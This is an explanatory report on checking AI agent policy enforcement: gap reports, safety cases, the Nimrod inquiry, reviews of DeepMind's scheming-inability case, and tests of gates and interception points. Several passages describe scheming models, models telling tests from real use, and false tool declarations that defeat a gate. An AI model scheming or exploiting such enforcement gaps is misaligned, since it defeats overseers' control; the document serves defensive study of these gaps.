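A system's default determines what happens to an action that no rule covers. The NOMOS gate allows any call that no rule blocks. FORGE lets the operator choose whether to allow or refuse an action that no rule mentions.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes the strict option further. Its system, CXI, requires the operator to classify every field of every tool it controls, for example as affecting what the tool does or only carrying text. CXI rejects any call with an unclassified field before the tool runs. If the airline added a "payout card" field to its refund tool and forgot to classify it, refunds would stop, and someone would fix the omission that day. A gate that allows unclassified fields by default would let the refunds go out, possibly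 to the wrong card.

This strictness applies to fields, not clauses. The airline could classify every field correctly and still have no check for C6.

| System | Unit reported | When | Can software read it? | Default when a check or rule is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: compilation report | Each rejected or repaired rule, with its clause | When the policy is compiled | Yes | Proceed |
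| Palumbo and colleagues: coverage check | Each numbered requirement without a rule | Before deployment | Yes | The operator chooses |
| Datla and colleagues: testability label | Each extracted rule, with a reason | When the rules are extracted | Yes | None, since the pipeline does not block actions |
| Habib and colleagues: standard export | Each condition the software cannot check | When the policy is exported | Only as a comment, which the Policy Machine ignores | Grant the permission without its condition |
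| Habib and colleagues: strict export | Each permission left out, with its condition | When the policy is exported | Yes, if the application uses the list | Refuse |
| Bouchekir and colleagues: downgraded rule | None | Never | No | Proceed, unless a language model objects |
| Santos-Grueiro: field check | Each call with an unclassified field | Before the call runs | Yes, as a rejected call | Refuse |
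| Azure OpenAI: filter error | The whole request | In the response | Yes | Proceed |

Most of the compilers' reports are available only before the agent starts work. When the NOMOS gate later returns "allow", its answer doesn't mention the clauses that never became rules. To fix this, the airline could give each compiled policy a version number and return it with every decision, along with a link to the list of clauses that have no rule. An auditor who found a misleading message six months later could then look up whether anything was checking C6 when the message was sent.

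## How do safety cases record what has not been shown?

A list of the clauses that have no rule would give the airline's auditor no reason to believe that the existing rules work or that the gaps are tolerable. Engineers in safety-critical industries argue such points in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Parts of this argument are usually still weak or missing when someone has to decide whether to deploy the system, and engineers have developed several ways to record those parts.

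### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about the system, such as "the agent never refunds a non-refundable fare". An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true. The smallest claims rest on evidence, such as test results or inspection records.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows a safety case as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals", and parallelograms hold strategies for breaking goals into smaller ones. Circles hold evidence, and other shapes hold context and assumptions. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning nobody has yet supplied an argument or evidence for it. The current version of the standard also lets people draw challenges to a goal.

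Written as an indented list instead of a diagram, a small case for C3 might look like this:

- Goal 1: The agent never refunds a non-refundable fare.
  - Strategy: Show that the gate applies the rule, that its facts are right, and that no payment avoids it.
  - Goal 2: The gate refuses every refund on a fare recorded as non-refundable.
    - Evidence: In testing, the gate refused all 400 forbidden refunds.
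  - Goal 3: The fare records match the tickets sold.
    - Evidence: In March, staff compared 1,000 records with the tickets and found no mismatches.
    - Open defeater: In June, the airline began selling tickets through a partner, and clerks type in those fares by hand.
  - Goal 4: Every tool that can pay a customer goes through the gate.
    - Undeveloped.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Goal 3 has a defeater and Goal 4 is undeveloped, so they need different work. For Goal 4, someone has to list the payment tools and test each one, much as Kekatos and colleagues did after finding that three of their tools bypassed a check. Goal 3 already has evidence and would look finished without the defeater. Until staff check the partner's tickets, the airline has not shown that C3 holds, even though the gate passed every test.

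### Deficits, defeaters and residual doubts

Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, define an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. This definition is so broad that the March comparison had a deficit even before the partner's tickets arrived, because staff checked only a sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen records contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the sample size). If customers request 20,000 refunds a year on non-refundable tickets, the airline could wrongly pay about 60 of them, and that would still be consistent with the March result.

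Hawkins and colleagues recommend splitting the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument covers how the system controls each hazard. The confidence argument covers why the evidence and reasoning are trustworthy, which deficits remain, and why those are acceptable. Labels on the diagram connect each step of the safety argument to the matching part of the confidence argument. For C3, the claim that staff had compared the records would go in the safety argument, and the discussion of sample size would go in the confidence argument. The split keeps the safety argument short, but someone has to update both when the system changes.

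A defeater is more specific than a deficit. It may contradict a claim directly, as a report of a refund on a non-refundable fare would contradict Goal 1. It may instead break the link between the evidence and the claim, as the partner's tickets do. Even if the records are perfect, the March comparison can no longer show it.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. It asks the people writing a case to search for defeaters deliberately, because they would otherwise tend to look for evidence that they are right. They record each defeater together with how they resolved it. The airline could resolve its own in several ways:

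- Staff compare the partner's tickets with the records and find no errors, which refutes the defeater.
- The airline sends all refunds on partner tickets to a person, which changes the system so that the defeater no longer matters.
- A manager decides that the partner sells too few tickets to justify either step, and accepts the defeater as a residual doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow the last option because some doubts are unavoidable, but they require someone to make the decision consciously and record it in the case. This option leaves C3 without demonstrated enforcement for partner tickets, so the gate's gap report should list those tickets too.

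### Conditions for the next party

Sometimes the people writing a safety case cannot resolve a doubt because it depends on what someone else does with their product. The railway and car industries have formal procedures for passing such doubts on.

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, requires suppliers to state "safety-related application conditions", which others must meet for the product to be safe. A signalling system usually combines several products, each with its own safety case. The company writing the safety case for the whole system must either show that the system fulfils each condition in those cases or add the condition to its own list.

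A company that makes axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels, might require installers to keep the sensors away from certain electrical equipment, and require tests every six months. The company that designs the signalling for a line can meet the first condition in its layout. It can't carry out the tests, so it passes that condition to the railway's operator, who has to add the tests to the maintenance schedule.

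Car parts raise a similar problem because suppliers often design them before they know which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to make assumptions about the car. A chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding. The supplier documents these assumptions of use, typically in a safety manual, and the company that builds the part into a vehicle must check them against the real design. If an assumption is false, the companies have to work out the effect and, where necessary, change the vehicle or the part.

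| Condition | Who states it | Who must discharge it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sensors away from certain equipment | Axle counter's maker | Designer of the line's signalling | Carry it forward, or choose another sensor |
| Test the sensors every six months | Axle counter's maker, then the signalling designer | Railway operator | The safety case no longer supports using the system |
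| A separate circuit restarts the chip | Chip maker | Company that builds the chip into a vehicle | Change the vehicle or the part |
| Fare records match the tickets sold | Developer of the airline's gate | Team that maintains the records | Send the affected refunds to a person |

Most of the AI gap reports described earlier fill in only the first two columns. For example, Microsoft lists the languages in which it tested its text filters, but a developer who uses the filters in another language doesn't have to respond to that gap. Under a rule like the railway one, the developer would have to show that the application serves only the tested languages, or pass that condition on to whoever runs the application.

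A supplier can also use such a rule to avoid responsibility. It could add a condition that "operators must be competent", which no operator can prove, and cite it after an accident. Conditions are much more useful when the recipient can test them, as a maintenance team can with a six-monthly check.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe.

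The aircraft had a recent safety case, which was meant to find hazards like this one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures should not be added together, because "Open" describes progress and "Unclassified" describes the level of risk, so some hazards may have had both labels.

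The documents therefore recorded that much of the work was unfinished. But the inquiry found that BAE gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ, the customer's independent adviser, did not read BAE's reports and still supported the sign-off. The Ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire risk from the hot pipe as "Tolerable", although the inquiry concluded that the risk was plainly not tolerable.

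The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the accident avoidable and the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

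A label such as "Open" would have been more useful if the customer could not sign off the case without seeing how many hazards were open and naming someone to close each one. Even that might not have been enough for the hot pipe, because the Ministry's team did eventually rate that hazard, but wrongly, and the number of open hazards falls even when one is closed badly.

### How sure is sure enough?

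AI researchers began adapting safety cases with little agreement on what a good one should contain. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposed dividing an AI system into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors it. A developer would first argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then argue the same for interactions between subsystems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

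That leaves open how confident a developer needs to be in the explanation. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that a model cannot give significant help to cyberattackers. The part they examined has seven components, and all of them have to hold. They wanted 95% confidence in the overall claim and calculated how much each component would need. If the components are independent and equally certain, each with confidence p, then:

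p⁷ = 0.95
p ≈ 0.993

If an overall claim needs 95% confidence and depends on seven components, multiplying the confidences means each component needs about 99.3%. A second method adds the doubts instead. Dividing the allowed 5% total doubt by seven gives about 0.7% for each component, which is almost the same result. If each component had only 95% confidence, multiplying would give about 70% for the overall claim.

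Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. But the result depends on how the argument is structured. If two independent arguments support the same claim and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. Real arguments often share assumptions, which makes the chance that both fail higher than this.

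The individual probabilities are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts to estimate them, which makes the process easier to repeat but does not ensure the estimates are right. They found that working through the estimates could improve a safety case even when the final number was doubtful. A decision-maker also needs to know where the doubt lies, because "95% confident" could describe a case with many small uncertainties or one with a single serious defeater.

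Some developers have started to produce such estimates for their own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers and outside researchers are exploring structured ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests, taking into account how well the controls work together.

### An outside review of a published case

Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In one branch of the argument, the company claims that a scheming model would need both some awareness of its own situation and stealth comparable to that of the best humans to cause such harm. In the other, it uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

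*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. It praises the case as unusually explicit about its structure and about some of its own possible defeaters. The reviewers then looked for others. Two of them each examined every step of one branch and criticised the other's findings, and the team added the resulting defeaters to the argument.

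Several gaps came from missing definitions. The case doesn't define "severe harm", and the reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They wanted the case to explain what behaviour would make it invalid, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. These gaps are in some ways worse than an open defeater, because nobody can investigate a claim properly without knowing what it covers.

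The reviewers also challenged the first branch, which DeepMind supported partly by claiming that people subject to normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two software accidents caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

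The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. The reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion for financial losses, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's safety case is about a model that intends harm. But if an honest mistake can get through normal oversight and cause this much damage, a model might only need to make a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake. DeepMind's case would need to give a reason to rule that out.

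The review applies Assurance 2.0's standard of "indefeasible" confidence, under which no credible doubt may remain that could change the conclusion. It lists unresolved defeaters among the faults in DeepMind's argument. They do make the argument incomplete, but counting them as faults could discourage developers from publishing their doubts. A reviewer should treat a disclosed defeater as unfinished work, which is much less serious than knowingly leaving one out.

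### What the person deciding does not understand

A safety case can be thorough and still fail if the person relying on it does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming more common as companies move faster and use AI to write their safety documents. They propose that decision-makers write a short case about their own understanding, with evidence that they can explain the system, predict its behaviour and challenge the argument. Decision-makers would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

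They worked through this for an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. One part of its safety case concerns taking the agent out of use if it misbehaves. Three of the challenges to that part involve timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is supposed to hold, and code already in shipped products. Shipped code is a problem because switching off the agent does not stop a robot already running that code in a customer's factory.

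Like a carmaker that buys a chip, RobotCorp needs to know what the model's developer assumed. But Barrett and colleagues note that developers of frontier AI do not currently provide component safety cases that customers could build on, so RobotCorp would have to guess many of the conditions it is supposed to meet. The proposal also needs more testing, because the researchers designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

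### Safety cases before training

OpenAI wants to apply similar methods before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

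The guidelines give doubts a more formal role than the Nimrod case did. As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes them, the process works as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety documentation, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
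3. The training team responds to the dissent report.
4. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

The DeepMind reviewers found no statement of what would make the case invalid, and the last step addresses this. The dissent report also eases the burden of finding faults in one's own work. Its weak point is the third step, because a team can respond to a doubt without resolving it. In Assurance 2.0's terms, each item in the report should end up refuted, fixed or explicitly accepted by someone with the authority to accept it. OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice, so it is too early to know how often a dissent will stop a run.

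### Lists of doubts as paperwork

Writing down a doubt takes much less work than resolving it. A developer could list 300 defeaters, mark most of them "accepted" and cite the length of the list as evidence of care. Language models make this easier, since they can produce plausible doubts almost without limit. Readers may also miss an important defeater in such a long list.

*The Nimrod Review*, the full report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, argues that when a diagram's top goal states that the aircraft is acceptably safe, the people filling in the boxes below it may look only for support. Haddon-Cave also complained about GSN charts that stretched for yards and had become an end in themselves. He suggested calling safety cases "Risk Cases" instead. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises his principles for them, including that they should be succinct, home-grown, proportionate and "document-lite".

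A shorter document helps only if it keeps the most important doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much each would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve. At the airline, the doubt about the partner's hand-typed fares would rank near the top because errors are likely, they would directly cause forbidden refunds, and staff could check a sample in a day. A doubt about whether the test of 400 refunds covered every currency might rank lower if the gate's rule never uses the currency.

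The people who make this ranking may also want the system to launch, so someone outside the team should be able to change the order. It would also help to record what each defeater changed. If none of the defeaters recorded over a year led to a new test, a restriction or a delay, the list probably isn't affecting decisions.

### Unsolved science in the safety case

A deeper objection is that engineering alone cannot resolve some doubts about advanced AI. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying the standard methods to such systems quickly leads to open scientific problems in "agent foundations", a field that asks basic questions about what agents are and how they pursue goals.

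According to Long, safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system. The safety case misses risks the designer is responsible for if the boundary is too small, and makes the designer answer for things they cannot control if it is too large. Engineers then specify the system's operating conditions, usually concentrating on intended use and leaving aside deliberate attacks.

A capable agent could undermine each of these steps. An agent that writes its own tools or starts other agents changes what is inside the boundary. One that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, so test results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. If a model pursues aims of its own, the threat comes from inside the system, even when everyone is using it as intended.

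*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* gives an example in which favourable evidence reduces the estimated chance that a model is scheming to 3%, an outcome its author considers only about 15% likely. To bring existential risk down to 0.25%, the developer would still need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the system were safe than if it were not. That would change the odds from 3 to 97 to about 0.23 to 97, or just under 0.25%. Nobody has an established method for producing evidence that strong about a model's hidden aims.

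A safety case can be useful even if it doesn't succeed. If nobody can support the goal "the model has no hidden aims", the diagram can show it as undeveloped, so the people deciding whether to deploy the model can see that the goal is unsupported. This helps only if they are willing to delay or restrict its release. If they have already decided to launch, marking the goal as undeveloped will do as little good as recording hazards as open did in the Nimrod safety case.

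Developers can also choose arguments that depend less on the missing science. An inability argument is meant to show that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, and a control argument is meant to show that safeguards would stop it. Neither requires proof of the model's goals. But DeepMind's inability argument still depended on a theory of which skills a scheming model needs, and the outside reviewers found that theory poorly supported. A control argument depends on an assumption about how well the model can get around its safeguards, and that assumption may not hold for the next model.

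The objection is much weaker against narrow claims. To finish its case for C3, the airline needs accurate fare records and a complete list of the tools that can pay customers. It can check both without knowing anything about the agent's aims, as long as the agent cannot alter the records, the gate or its own set of tools.

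## How can a gap report be checked against what is really enforced?

The airline's case for C3 relies partly on the gate's own report, which lists C1, C2 and C3 as enforced. Whoever wrote that report may have misread the code, or a later change may have made it false. Write D for the clauses a report declares enforced and E, as before, for those the mechanism really enforces. The report can then be wrong in two ways:

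false assurance = D \ E
unclaimed enforcement = E \ D

If the gate's lookup of managers' approvals stops working, C2 is in D but not in E, and large refunds go out while everyone believes a manager has approved them. The opposite error is less harmful. If the booking tool now sends every confirmation but the report still lists C4 as a gap, staff waste time looking for missing e-mails. Anyone can find D by reading the report, but to find E, someone has to try to break each clause and see what happens.

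### What counts as covered

Computer security has had this problem for years. MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and many companies judge security products by how many techniques they "cover". In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial products. Each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques. Without the rules marked as low or medium risk, which security staff are less likely to act on, coverage fell to 25% or 26%.

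A technique counted as covered if it had a single rule, however many ways there were to carry it out. The products also labelled the same threats differently, so two of them could cover the same technique without detecting the same attacks. Listing C5 as covered just because the airline has a classifier would be a similar mistake.

### Schemas that software accepts but does not enforce

Tools that control the format of a model's output make it easier to measure the difference between D and E. Developers often specify the format in JSON Schema, a language for rules about structured data. A schema for the airline's refund tool might require a booking number and an amount of at most 500. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. At each step, it removes every possible next token (a word or part of a word) that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest.

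Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, defined three kinds of coverage for this software:

- Declared coverage: the software accepts the schema without rejecting it or crashing.
- Empirical coverage: the outputs produced in an experiment comply with the schema.
- True coverage: the software permits every output the schema allows and blocks every output it forbids.

Sampling outputs can reveal a gap in coverage, since one forbidden output that gets through is enough to prove it. But because there are infinitely many possible outputs, sampling cannot prove that coverage is complete.

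The researchers divided empirical by declared coverage to get a compliance rate, which estimates how far a developer can rely on the software once it has accepted a schema. These are some of their results for large schemas collected from GitHub, each with 100 to 500 fields:

| Software | Declared | Empirical | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no constraints | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
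| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| OpenAI's service | 9% | 9% | 100% |

XGrammar accepted more schemas than Guidance but produced fewer compliant outputs, so a developer who compared only acceptance would have picked the less reliable tool. OpenAI's service rejected most of the schemas and complied with those it accepted, but it ran a different model, so its empirical figure is not directly comparable with the others. Some of the failures were probably timeouts rather than unenforced rules, since the researchers counted both.

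More seriously, empirical coverage can be high even when a constraint is broken, because the model may comply without it. On a set of simpler schemas, the model complied 90% of the time with no constraints and only 93% with XGrammar, so software that accepted every schema and enforced nothing would have scored 90%.

Geng and colleagues therefore ran a second test without a model. The official JSON Schema test suite contains examples marked valid or invalid, and they fed these to each tool one token at a time to see which it allowed. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid example in 38 of the 43 categories they used, while Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. When Guidance didn't support a feature, it usually reported the gap by rejecting the schema, while XGrammar usually accepted the schema without reporting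 the gap.

Those results are for software from late 2024. *GRID* (2026) introduces a newer tool and compares it with XGrammar and with llguidance, the engine inside Guidance, on 315 schemas:

| Result | GRID | llguidance | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the schema | 79 | 62 | 0 |
| Blocked a valid output | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Allowed an invalid output | 68 | 0 | 37 |

GRID's developers attribute all 68 of its errors in the last row to limits on values that the tool deliberately ignores, and they list them in a benchmark report. The airline's refund limit of 500 is probably this kind of limit. A developer whose schema compiled without a warning would have no reason to look for that list, so it would be better for the compiler to name each ignored rule when it accepts the schema.

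Refusing a schema also creates work for the developer, who has to simplify it or check the output afterwards. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema, and that none of them produced a valid result with a 369-field schema for company filings.

Software can also enforce a rule that nobody asked for. Some tools for diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once, force the fields of an output into a fixed order that JSON Schema does not require. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction and raised one model's accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 37% to 82%. As with the baggage gate described earlier, a list of unenforced clauses would not have revealed the problem.

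### One policy at four interception points

A schema usually applies in one place, but an operator may apply the same agent policy in several. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* tests whether it has the same effect in each. Its author, Shaw, built the system under test, Oathpost, in which a single decision service evaluates the policy. Four kinds of software can intercept an agent's action and ask the service about it:

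- a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code
- a gateway in front of a tool server
- a proxy that handles the agent's network traffic
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call

Shaw took the test cases supplied with the system and generated 1,360 more, for a total of 1,540 that the service could evaluate. Each case describes a proposed action, including the caller's role, the arguments and sometimes a destination. Shaw sent every case through the wrapper, then through each of the other three interception points where possible, and compared the decisions, the result for every rule and the audit records. A separate recorder captured what each interception point sent to the service, and a dummy tool recorded whether the action ran, so the comparison did not depend on the interception points' own reports.

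Some cases could not go through every interception point. An ordinary web request, for example, has no field for the chain of people and agents who delegated a task. The test software marks such a case "not expressible", attaches a reason code such as "no_delegation_chain", and never counts it as agreement. The table shows how many cases reached a decision at each interception point.

| What the rules concern | Wrapper | Gateway | Proxy | Hook |
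|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Permitted tools | 35 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Arguments | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Destination | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| Frequency of calls | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Delegated authority | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| All cases | 1,540 | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |

The gateway could not carry 1,195 cases, the proxy 367 and the hook 1,188. In the 1,865 comparisons that were possible, the decision, the reasons and the audit record always matched the wrapper's. Reporting only "1,865 out of 1,865" would be accurate but would omit the 2,750 comparisons that could not be made.

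Much of this shortfall came from the test set-up. For 878 of the gateway's missing cases and 857 of the hook's, the test software had not been configured to supply the destination or the delegation chain, although the real products can obtain at least some of this information. The gateway's other 317 missing cases, the hook's other 331 and all 367 of the proxy's reflect limits of the interception points. Shaw made this division by reading the source code and has not tested the missing routes. A gap report should distinguish "cannot enforce" from "not tested", because an operator would respond to the first by adding another control and to the second by running more tests.

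The hook also failed to produce a decision in five generated cases, all with an unusual kind of argument. It stopped before querying the decision service because its preliminary check was based on a wrong assumption about what the service would accept. In a session set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. In a session set to fail open, it did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing evidence. Whether the call then ran would depend on the coding agent's own permission settings, which Shaw did not test. Reviewing the policy or the decision service would not have revealed the defect, because both were correct. The test cases supplied with the system also missed it, because none contained that kind of argument.

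### A rule that did not apply

Interception points can also agree with each other and still leave a clause unenforced. In Oathpost, a policy can restrict an agent to a list of destinations. If a call reaches the decision service without a destination, the service marks that rule "not applicable" and allows the call, because it denies calls only when a rule fails.

Two of the supplied test cases expect this result, and the wrapper, gateway and hook all produce it. This is reasonable for a tool such as a calculator, which contacts nobody. But suppose the airline allows its agent to send customer data only to the airline's own payment company, and enforces this rule through a gateway that never supplies destinations. The airline would have no control over where the data goes, even though the rule is in the policy and the tests pass. The audit record would show "not applicable" for each call,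 which an auditor could notice later.

The airline could require a destination for any tool that uses the network and refuse calls without one. Shaw also proposes a check, not yet built, that would run at deployment and list the interception points where each rule can take effect. The list would amount to a gap report generated from the configuration, and it would have shown the airline the missing control before the first call.

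### Testing the tests

A clean test result is weak evidence if the tests would pass even when enforcement was broken. To check for this, Shaw deliberately broke the interception points in ten ways, such as forwarding a call that the service had denied. The tests detected the fault in all 2,660 combinations of case and fault where it could make a difference. However, the faults came from the test suite's own list, so the tests had been designed to catch them.

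The way the tests detected the faults is more informative than their perfect score. One fault removed the arguments from a request before it reached the decision service. In 97 of the 217 cases where this could matter, losing the arguments did not change the decision under the current policy. The tests detected the fault in those 97 cases only by comparing the recorded request with the original call.

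The airline could have a fault like this for months without any wrong decisions. Suppose the software that connects the agent to the gate drops the currency from every refund request. Every decision is still right because no current rule uses the currency. If the airline later adds a limit on refunds in foreign currencies, the gate won't have the information it needs to apply it, and tests that compare only "allow" and "reject" decisions won't have revealed the fault beforehand.

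Shaw also used mutation testing, in which a program makes one small change to the source code, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal", and runs the tests to see whether any result differs. Oathpost evaluates each request with two policy engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one case, but 25% changed no test result. Some of that 25% behave exactly like the original, so the tests missed at most 25% of these changes.

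Five of the altered versions changed code that both engines use, so both gave the same wrong answer. The tests caught these errors only because a person had written down the correct answer. The supplied cases also missed 73 of 149 altered versions of the interception points' code. In one of these, which the generated cases did catch, the software no longer passed on information about whose authority a call was made under.

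An operator who reads "all tests passed" in a gap report should therefore ask what share of deliberate faults the same tests missed. That figure also needs some caution in this study, because one person built the system, the tests, the cases and the faults. The cases were synthetic, and no real coding agent took part. The study is good evidence for the method, but not for how other products would perform.

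### Comparing a control's records with what the computer did

Tests like these cover only actions that reach an interception point, because an action that never reaches one leaves no decision to compare. Toyoda and colleagues, whose list of 15 action paths appeared in the first section, deal with this by checking a control's records against a source the control does not produce.

The guardscope framework works in two stages. First, an analyst uses the control's source code to predict which of the 15 paths the control can check. The analyst labels each path "checkable", "not checkable", "conditional" or "uncertain", and cites evidence from particular files. The framework then replays a fixed set of 15 actions and compares the control's decision records with the operating-system kernel's record of what happened, collected by a separate sensor.

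The researchers treat the control's records as claims to be checked against the kernel's record. If a control reports that it denied an action, the framework confirms the denial only if the kernel recorded no trace of the action. Each run also begins with an action that the policy must deny, and measurement starts only after the control has refused that action and recorded the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would appear to have gaps.

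In one arrangement, a gateway worked alongside the agent program's own permission checks. Seven of the 15 actions went through a check, and the other eight took effect without any policy evaluation, as the analysis had predicted. A product that works inside the kernel also checked seven of the 15. A control in the kernel could in principle check every path these actions used, but what this product checks depends on which kernel events its developers chose to monitor. A report based on position alone would therefore have overstated its coverage.

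The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 remain untested. The researchers also classify dozens of existing products, mostly from documentation, and those entries are still declared coverage. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, not that the control made the right decision. If the airline's gate approved every refund it received, guardscope would count all of them as checked. An operator needs this measurement to find actions that avoid a control, and tests like Shaw's to find wrong decisions about actions that reach it.

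The airline could apply the same idea without a kernel sensor. It could compare its payment company's statement, which lists every refund paid, with the gate's log of the refunds it allowed. A refund that appears only in the statement must have bypassed the gate, perhaps through the goodwill tool that someone added later. The comparison would take a few minutes a day and would work even if the list of tools was out of date.

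### When the declarations a gate reads are false

A gate can work as designed and still produce a false report, because many gates rely on tool descriptions that someone else supplies. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) study a gate that hides high-risk tools from an agent unless the task needs them and the required authorisation is in place. The agent can't call a tool it hasn't been shown. To decide which tools to show, the gate reads a declaration of what each tool needs, what it does, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires.

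The gate relies entirely on what is declared about each tool, so a false declaration in an outside supplier's plug-in may cause it to reveal a dangerous tool at the wrong moment. In the researchers' tests, false statements about what a tool needs and does, taken together, defeated the gate every time, while a false risk label alone succeeded in a quarter of the trials. Someone with limited time should therefore check the statements about needs and effects before the risk labels.

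Iyer and Babu propose ContractGuard, which adds three checks:

1. It accepts a declaration only if a trusted party has signed it.
2. It compares each important field with a trusted reference copy and restores any that differ.
3. After a tool runs, it compares the result with the declared effects and discards anything undeclared before the gate can use it.

ContractGuard was tested on a benchmark of 100 tools, eight of them high-risk, using all 256 combinations of the modelled changes against each high-risk tool. With no checks, or with only the first or the first two, at least one combination wrongly exposed each of seven high-risk tools. The task could legitimately authorise the eighth. With all three checks, no combination wrongly exposed a tool. Six models from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI showed the same pattern on a smaller set of attacks. When the declarations were honest, ContractGuard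 did not change the rate of completed tasks.

The search also found an attack that the researchers' hand-written ones had missed. It got past an earlier version of the second check, which covered only the authorisations a tool could produce. The researchers then extended the check to all the fields the gate uses.

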